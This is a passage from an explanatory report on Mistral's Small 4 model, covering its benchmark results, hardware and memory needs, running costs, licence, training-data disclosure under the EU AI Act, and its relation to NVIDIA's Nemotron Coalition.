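Marie tested NVFP4 versions of Small 4, Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5 122B on NVIDIA B200 processors. Small 4 came last overall with reasoning on, although it did well on coding tests such as LiveCodeBench. It was further behind with reasoning off. Qwen was best at translation in almost all the languages tested, although Marie had hoped that a French company's model would be much better at translating into French.

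These results don't show how much Small 4 lost through compression, because they don't include the FP8 version's scores on the same tests. Nemotron also had an advantage, since NVIDIA had trained it partly in NVFP4.

Software faults can also reduce quality. In spring 2026, users of the NVFP4 version got warnings from SGLang about a mismatched scale format and a fault in how the software split text into tokens. The token-splitting fault affected capital letters and accents, which matter in French. One user fixed it by editing a file.

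### Why idle experts still take up memory

All 128 routed experts in a layer must stay loaded because different tokens use different ones, and the router chooses a layer's experts only after the previous layer has finished. If the choices were spread evenly, each expert would have a 96% chance of being used at least once within 100 tokens.

The software could leave the experts on disk and load them when needed, but this would be slow. Each token needs about 3.6 GB of routed experts in FP8. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 7 GB per second, which would limit the model to about two tokens per second. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would help, but loading the others would still cause delays.

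### How many processors?

Mistral AI lists the minimum hardware for the model as "4x NVIDIA HGX H100, 2x NVIDIA HGX H200, or 1x NVIDIA DGX B200". An HGX H100 is a board with four or eight processors, and a DGX B200 is a complete server with eight. Read literally, the first option could mean four eight-processor boards, which would have 2,560 GB of memory, more than 20 times what the parameters need.

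Mistral almost certainly means single processors. Its own command for starting the model splits it across two, and the other guides give similar numbers.

| Source | Version | Processors | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, minimum | not stated | 4 H100, 2 H200 or 1 B200 | 320, 282 or 180 GB |
| Mistral AI, recommended | not stated | 4 H100, 4 H200 or 2 B200 | 320, 564 or 360 GB |
| vLLM | FP8 | 2 H200, 2 B200 or 2 AMD MI300X | 282, 360 or 384 GB |
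| SGLang | FP8 | 2 H100, 2 H200 or 1 B200 | 160, 282 or 180 GB |
| vLLM | NVFP4, shorter context | 1 B200 | 180 GB |

Mistral AI's minimum is four H100s or two H200s, probably because two H100s have too little memory to spare. The command on the model card lets vLLM use 80% of the processors' memory, which is 128 GB on two H100s. After the parameters are loaded, 7 GB of that is left for all the caches and temporary results, compared with about 105 GB on two H200s.

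SGLang's guide restricts NVFP4 to Blackwell processors such as the B200, which can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. But Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists an H100 server as compatible, and software can convert the numbers to a format older processors support.

For personal computers, LM Studio gives a minimum of 65 GB of system memory. This figure must be for a version with about 4 bits per parameter, because the FP8 version wouldn't fit in 65 GB.

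### On a desk

Hobbyists had Small 4 running on a desktop machine within a day of its release. The first configuration in the NVIDIA forum thread used an ASUS computer, which has the same chip and 128 GB of memory as the DGX Spark. The software couldn't yet handle the model's compressed KV cache, so the user switched to ordinary attention. This limited the context to 40,000 tokens, because a cache for 42,000 needed 23.07 GB and only 22.96 GB was free. The model took seven to eight minutes to load and generated about 27 tokens per second.

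A day later, newer software could use the compressed cache, with a window of 65,536 tokens. Speed depended on the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.2 |
| 8,000 | 33.0 |
| 32,000 | 31.7 |
| 60,000 | 17.7 |

Ten simultaneous requests got about 100 tokens per second in total, or 10 each.

In the SGLang thread, William reports reaching 93 tokens per second with 16 requests using the EAGLE add-on, but an earlier set-up crashed at 32 requests. The startup log also confirms the size of the released model's KV cache, showing 19.55 GB for 910,897 tokens, or 22.5 KiB per token if the log counts in GiB.

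The vLLM container that Mistral supplied didn't run on the Spark's type of processor, so users had to combine unofficial builds. Later in the thread, a user reported that the standard release of vLLM 0.21 worked without modification.

A desktop machine runs a mixture-of-experts model much faster than a dense model of similar size. The dense Medium 3.5 is only slightly larger than Small 4, but *Performance report*, another NVIDIA forum thread, lists its speed on a DGX Spark as about 2 tokens per second, or 7 to 9 with a draft model.

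### Renting processors or paying per token

A company can rent processors to run Small 4 or pay Mistral $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Suppose two H200s cost $6 an hour. This is an assumed price, because rents vary with the provider and the length of the contract. Renting breaks even when

0.15 × I + 0.60 × O = 6

where I and O are the millions of input and output tokens per hour.

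| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price from Mistral | Requests per hour to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 1,000 | 300 | 0.033 cents | 18,200 |
| Chat with reasoning | 1,000 | 2,600 | 0.17 cents | 3,500 |
| Question about a long document | 50,000 | 500 | 0.78 cents | 770 |

For short chats, the company would need five requests per second, day and night. The processors could probably handle that, since it is only about 1,500 output tokens per second, but few companies have so much steady traffic. If the company rented the processors around the clock but all its requests came during 176 working hours a month, it would need about 21 requests per second in those hours.

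An online shop with 100,000 short messages a month would pay Mistral $33. Renting the processors would cost $4,380, before paying anyone to maintain the system. At half the assumed rent, the shop would still need more than six million messages a month for renting to break even.

Artificial Analysis's blended price of $0.10 per million tokens is a better guide to the cost of running agents, which resend a lot of text. At that price, $6 buys 60 million tokens.

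Buying a desktop machine doesn't save much either. A $4,000 machine that generates 29 tokens per second for eight hours a day would produce about 50 cents' worth of output a day at Mistral's prices, so it would take 22 years to pay for itself, ignoring electricity and the value of the input. At 93 tokens per second around the clock, with two input tokens for each output token, it would take about a year and a half.

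The better reasons to run Small 4 privately are control over confidential data, offline use and protection against Mistral withdrawing or changing the service. A company with spare processors also has a much lower break-even point.

### Training it further

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, can take far more memory than running it. NVIDIA offers a recipe for fine-tuning Small 4 to answer questions about medical images, and tested the recipe on 32 H100 GPUs.

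A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. This holds the parameter, a more precise copy of it, the direction in which to adjust it and running averages of earlier adjustments. For Small 4, the total is about 1.9 terabytes, and 32 H100s have 2.56 terabytes. The memory must hold these values for all the experts, even though each training example uses only some of them.

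Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on. They avoid most of the extra memory that full fine-tuning needs, but the frozen model still has to fit in memory. Fitting it was harder at launch because Hugging Face's Transformers library couldn't load Small 4's 8-bit (FP8) weights. Mistral supplied code that converted them to 16 bits, which doubled their size.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

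Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets people run Small 4, change it, build it into products and sell those products without paying Mistral or publishing their changes. It also grants them a licence to any Mistral patents that the model necessarily uses. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

The licence is permanent for those who follow its terms, so Mistral can't revoke it for copies people already have. The model comes with no warranty, and the licence doesn't let companies use Mistral's trademarks to sell their own versions. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence grants.

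Mistral's model card also prohibits users from infringing other people's rights, including intellectual property rights. Users of NVIDIA's free hosted version must also follow NVIDIA's trial terms, and NVIDIA's copy of the card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License alongside Apache 2.0. Companies that want only the Apache licence can download the model from Mistral's page.

Mistral has not used Apache 2.0 for its larger models since Small 4. Hugging Face lists the licence of Medium 3.5 as "other", and Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). A custom licence can restrict commercial use or set other conditions, so a company's lawyers have to check it separately. Most already know Apache 2.0, which is an advantage for Small 4.

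Downloads were substantial but not exceptional. Hugging Face showed 81,300 in August 2026, on a counter that normally covers the previous month. LM Studio showed 298 in April. Neither figure is a count of users, because one company may download the model many times and automated systems download it too.

### Open weights, but not open source

Anyone can use Small 4's parameters freely, but nobody outside Mistral can reproduce its training.

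| Part of the model | What Mistral has released |
|---|---|
| Parameters | All of them, under Apache 2.0 |
| Code for running the model | Available in public programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp |
| Training code | Not released |
| Training data | A summary only |

Mistral calls Small 4 open source, but the missing training code is enough to disqualify it under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index instead grades openness by degree, giving credit for freely usable weights and for disclosure of data and training methods. A model like Small 4 does well on weights and poorly on disclosure.

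A hospital can run Small 4 on its own computers and fine-tune it without asking Mistral. But it can't check whether the training data included the medical benchmark it wants to test the model on. If it did, the model's score would be misleadingly high.

### What Mistral discloses about the data

NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". This was already company policy. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies AI models, gave Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quoted the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

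Article 53 of the EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of the content used to train a model. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum level of detail. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they must still publish this summary.

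The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but compliance was slow. In December 2025, the European digital-policy think tank Open Future complained in an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without meaningful summaries. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries from various companies.

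Small 4's summary got the same two Cs as the one for Mistral's smaller model, Ministral 3 3B. As an example of what a C can mean, AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) reports that Mistral doesn't list the websites it collected text from and leaves out some of the large public datasets it used. A newspaper therefore can't use that summary to find out whether Mistral trained the smaller model on its articles.

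The Ministral summary contains some useful facts, including that the model builds on Mistral Small 3.1, but even its date is unreliable. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives its last update as 31 July 2025, four months before the model came out. The lab's date of 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, is much more likely.

The default instructions that LM Studio supplies with Small 4 give 1 October 2023 as the date the model's knowledge was last updated, almost two and a half years before its release. The line may be left over from an older model, so it is weak evidence of when the training data ends.

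### Safety testing

The AI Act requires risk assessments and other safety measures only for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Small 4 would reach the threshold after training on about 250 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, so Small 4 is very probably below the threshold.

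Mistral's launch post and model card don't report how often Small 4 refuses harmful requests or how well its safeguards withstand users' attempts to bypass them. The launch post refers customers to Mistral's AI Governance Hub for technical documentation. NVIDIA's copy of the card advises developers to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements.

Mistral AI published more for its flagship, Large 4, which it reports refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests from three public test sets. This figure does not measure Small 4, which is a different model with different training.

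Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Marie tested Small 4's abilities rather than its safety. Others may have tested its safety, but a company shouldn't assume from good scores on other tests that the model is safe for its purpose. The company would need to try harmful requests from its own field, in both reasoning modes and in every language it supports. It should repeat these tests after fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless.

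Companies that run the weights themselves also have to set up their own filters and install any updates, because Mistral can't monitor their copies for misuse or correct faults in them.

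## What is the Nemotron Coalition, and what did Mistral join?

The Nemotron Coalition is a group of AI companies that NVIDIA brought together to help develop Nemotron, its family of open models. Mistral was one of the coalition's eight founding members and was to build its first model with NVIDIA. By early December 2026, neither company had released a model described as the coalition's first. Small 4 is Mistral's own model, and there seems to be no evidence that the coalition had any part in it.

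### NVIDIA's own models

NVIDIA, best known for its processors, also trains language models that anyone can download. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page from August 2026, describes Nemotron as a family of models mainly for agents that work for hours and call a model thousands of times. Most of those calls are routine, so a large model is meant to plan the work and a cheaper one to carry it out. NVIDIA (2025) announced the current generation, Nemotron 3, in three sizes: Nano (30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active), Super (120 billion, 12 billion active) and Ultra (550 billion, 55 billion active).

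Many Nemotron models of 2024 and 2025 were modified versions of Meta's Llama. NVIDIA has since moved to its own design, which combines a mixture of experts with two kinds of layer for handling context. Most of these layers use Mamba-2, which stores context in a fixed amount of memory, making a window of a million tokens practical. A few use attention instead, because Mamba-2 is weak at retrieving one specific fact from a long text. The Super and Ultra models also compress the list of numbers representing each token before sending it to the experts, which lets them have four times as many experts for the same amount of computation.

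NVIDIA discloses far more about training than Mistral does. It has published its training recipes, along with about 50 million examples from the later stages of training and more than 10 trillion tokens of text from the first stage. Under the agreement for the first-stage text, however, companies may use it only to train their own models and may not pass it on. NVIDIA can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which companies have 14 days to delete every copy.

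### Eight founders and one planned model

NVIDIA (2026) announced the coalition on 16 March at its GTC conference and described what it expected from each member.

| Founding member | Known for | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image generation | Skills in handling images and other media |
| Cursor | AI coding software | Performance requirements from real use, and test data |
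| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and reasoning over long tasks |
| **Mistral AI** | Open-weight language models | Development of efficient, customisable frontier models |
| Perplexity | AI search | Accessible, high-performing AI systems |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | AI for Indian languages | Development of language AI for individual countries |
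| Thinking Machines Lab | Tools for customising models | Collaboration on data |

These commitments are loose. According to the announcement, members "may contribute" data, tests, research and staff, and will continue to develop their own models. Cursor's head, Michael Truell, promised performance requirements and test datasets. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab wrote only that her company was keen to support the coalition's mission.

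Mistral had the most clearly defined role. It would work with NVIDIA on the coalition's first project, a **base model**. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other members would help with post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. NVIDIA would then build its next generation of models, Nemotron 4, on the result.

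The two companies would train the model on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's computing service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said Mistral would take "a leading role in training" together with NVIDIA. The announcement doesn't include the model's size, its release date, or how the companies would split the work and the cost.

NVIDIA promised that the finished model would be "open sourced" but didn't name a licence or promise to publish the training data. If NVIDIA follows its recent practice, it will use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA's reference page points out that the Open Source Initiative has not approved this licence and recommends the term "open weights".

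### Small 4 came out on the same day

Mistral AI announced Small 4 and that it had joined the coalition in the same post, but the model doesn't appear to be a result of the coalition. The post presents Small 4 as the next model in Mistral's own Small family and mentions the coalition in a single sentence. NVIDIA's announcement of the coalition doesn't mention Small 4.

The timing also counts against a connection, because people could already download Small 4 on 16 March, when the coalition's first model was still a plan. Small 4 is not a renamed Nemotron either. It is almost the same size as Nemotron 3 Super, but it uses compressed attention in all 36 layers and has about half as many active parameters.

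NVIDIA's documented role in Small 4 was helping people run and adapt it. NVIDIA optimised the model for vLLM and SGLang, hosted free trials, packaged it for company servers as a NIM (a ready-made software container), and offered its NeMo tools for fine-tuning.

Of these, NVIDIA normally charges only for the NIM package. Production use requires a licence that costs $4,500 per processor per year, or $1 per processor-hour in the cloud. For Small 4 on two H200s, that would be $9,000 a year. A company can avoid the fee by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them with vLLM.

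### Earlier ties

Mistral and NVIDIA had already built a model together, Mistral NeMo, which they released in July 2024. It is the language model behind Pixtral 12B. Crypto Briefing's *Nvidia and Mistral AI partner to accelerate open-source AI* describes Mistral NeMo as meant for chatbots and coding. NVIDIA made a smaller version, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, by removing parts of the network and training the rest to imitate the original. Despite the similar names, Mistral NeMo is a single model, NeMo is NVIDIA's set of tools, and Nemotron is NVIDIA's family of models.

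In December 2025, NVIDIA announced that it had optimised the Mistral 3 models for its hardware, much as it later did for Small 4.

NVIDIA is also a shareholder. It took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round of September 2025, according to Longport, an investor news service. ASML invested €1.3 billion of that, which leaves at most €400 million for NVIDIA and the other investors. At the valuation of €11.7 billion, that would buy about 3.4% of the company. NVIDIA may have held other shares, but the stake it bought in that round was far too small to give it control.

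Mistral's dependence on NVIDIA's products is probably more important. Mistral trains and runs its models on NVIDIA processors, and every minimum hardware set-up it lists for Small 4 uses them.

### Why would a chip maker give models away?

Kari Briski, the NVIDIA vice president in charge of its open models, told reporters that the company formed the coalition because most organisations lack the time, expertise and computing power to build a frontier model alone, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, presented open models as a way for students, scientists, start-ups and whole industries to take part in AI.

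NVIDIA also has a commercial reason, since a free model is worth more to a company that sells the hardware for it than to one that sells access to models. A business that downloads Small 4 pays Mistral nothing but still has to buy or rent processors, probably NVIDIA's. Agents increase the demand for processors because they call a model so often.

Niels (2026), in *NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition*, puts NVIDIA's planned investment at $26 billion over five years, roughly Mistral's valuation in September 2026. Niels, a co-founder of the software company Emelia, sees the coalition as a business strategy that could tie its users to NVIDIA's hardware. He also calls it an attempt to offer a Western alternative to the Chinese models that many companies run on their own servers.

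The commercial motive is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make the models less useful. The stronger criticism is about dependence on NVIDIA. The open weights themselves don't tie anyone to one manufacturer. vLLM's guide lists AMD processors for Small 4, and hobbyists run open models on Apple computers. The extras are less portable, because NIM packages are made for NVIDIA's processors and the NVFP4 format gives the most speed on NVIDIA's newest chips. A company that wants to avoid that dependence can use the ordinary weights with a program that supports several kinds of chip.

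It is also debatable how much of a coalition this is. TestingCatalog's *Mistral and Nvidia join forces to co-develop open-source models* (2026) interprets the plan as turning Nemotron from one company's product into a shared project. But NVIDIA supplies the computers and owns the brand, and a legal note under its announcement leaves the release and timing of its products to its "sole discretion". The announcement mentions no vote or veto for the other members.

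Computing power is probably the main attraction for Mistral. Training a large base model on DGX Cloud could save it a lot of money, depending on who pays, and the other members' data and tests could improve the model. But joining may also strengthen a competitor, since Nemotron models already compete directly with Small 4 and have scored higher in independent tests.

### Can Mistral still offer Europe independence?

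Mistral markets itself as the leading supplier of "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that its users control themselves. On its home page, it tells customers that "no one else should hold the strings" to their knowledge and intellectual property. A close partnership with an American chip maker may conflict with that promise, depending on which kind of independence a customer wants.

A French hospital that runs Small 4 on its own servers controls its data and its copy of the model, and the coalition doesn't change that. But the hospital probably needs NVIDIA processors, whose export the US government can restrict, and it will need more when they wear out or its workload grows. Mistral depended on these exports before it joined the coalition, and most AI companies in Europe depend on them too.

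The joint model is a harder case because Mistral would help train it on an American company's computers, and it would become part of an American product line. Europeans could still download it, and a permanent licence would protect the copies they already had, but they would have no such assurance about the next version.

NVIDIA makes different arguments for open models to different audiences. In a post about France, NVIDIA describes them as a way for organisations to inspect, adapt and audit AI in line with European rules, and names Mistral as a contributor of multimodal capabilities and expertise in model development. In December, NVIDIA presented its new open models, including Nemotron 4, as a way to "advance U.S. technology leadership". Both can be true, because a downloadable model gives its users control wherever they are. But if Europe wants its own companies to develop the best models,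 helping to build Nemotron 4 serves that aim only to the extent that Mistral gains skills, data or money for its own models.

### What had the coalition produced by December 2026?

NVIDIA released a steady stream of Nemotron models after March, but all of them belong to the existing generation.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Total parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 30 billion | Understanding video, sound, images and text |
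| June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | Planning and difficult reasoning |
| June | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Filtering harmful text and images |
| June | Nemotron 3.5 ASR | 0.6 billion | Speech recognition |
| August | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | Fast, routine steps in an agent's work |
| By October | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | General use, with image input |
| October | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | General use, with image input |

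On its reference page, which covers the models up to August, NVIDIA doesn't credit Mistral with work on any of them. The content filter builds on a model from another company, Google. Mistral doesn't seem to be credited for the two later models either. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a copy of Bolt for personal computers, lists only NVIDIA's training data.

The contribution of LangChain, another founding member, is easier to identify. NVIDIA trained Ultra to work with LangChain's Deep Agents software, and LangChain adjusted that software for Ultra. LangChain reported that a run with Ultra cost a tenth as much as one with leading closed models. But NVIDIA doesn't describe this work as a result of the coalition, and the two companies could have done it without one.

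The coalition has grown. By August, NVIDIA's product page showed twelve logos, including those of France's H Company and Nous Research, which had built a reasoning model on Mistral Small 3. Two cybersecurity companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, joined in December. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*, reports that partners contribute datasets, training environments and records of agents at work.

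On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that the first model of the new generation, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. Ultra and Lightning versions are to follow, without a date. NVIDIA expects Super to generate tokens up to five times faster, but as Faisal notes, nobody outside the company can test this yet, and NVIDIA has not disclosed the model's size, context window or training data. (An older model called Nemotron-4-340B, from June 2024, has nothing to do with the coalition.)

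Mistral's part in Nemotron 4 is still uncertain. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, names Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the partners developing the new family. In its own summary, NVIDIA credits the coalition with "data, expertise and domain intelligence", a vaguer description than in March, when it promised a jointly developed base model. Nemotron 4 may well include that model, but neither NVIDIA nor Mistral seems to have confirmed it.

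Mistral Large 4 is another candidate for the joint model. In October, Mistral AI's *Mistral Advances AI for Engineering with NVIDIA* listed the development of Large 4 as part of the two companies' existing joint work. But Mistral released Large 4 under its own name, and there seems to be no statement that it is the coalition's base model or that Nemotron 4 builds on it. NVIDIA may have helped with Large 4 as it did with Small 4, by making the model run well on NVIDIA processors.
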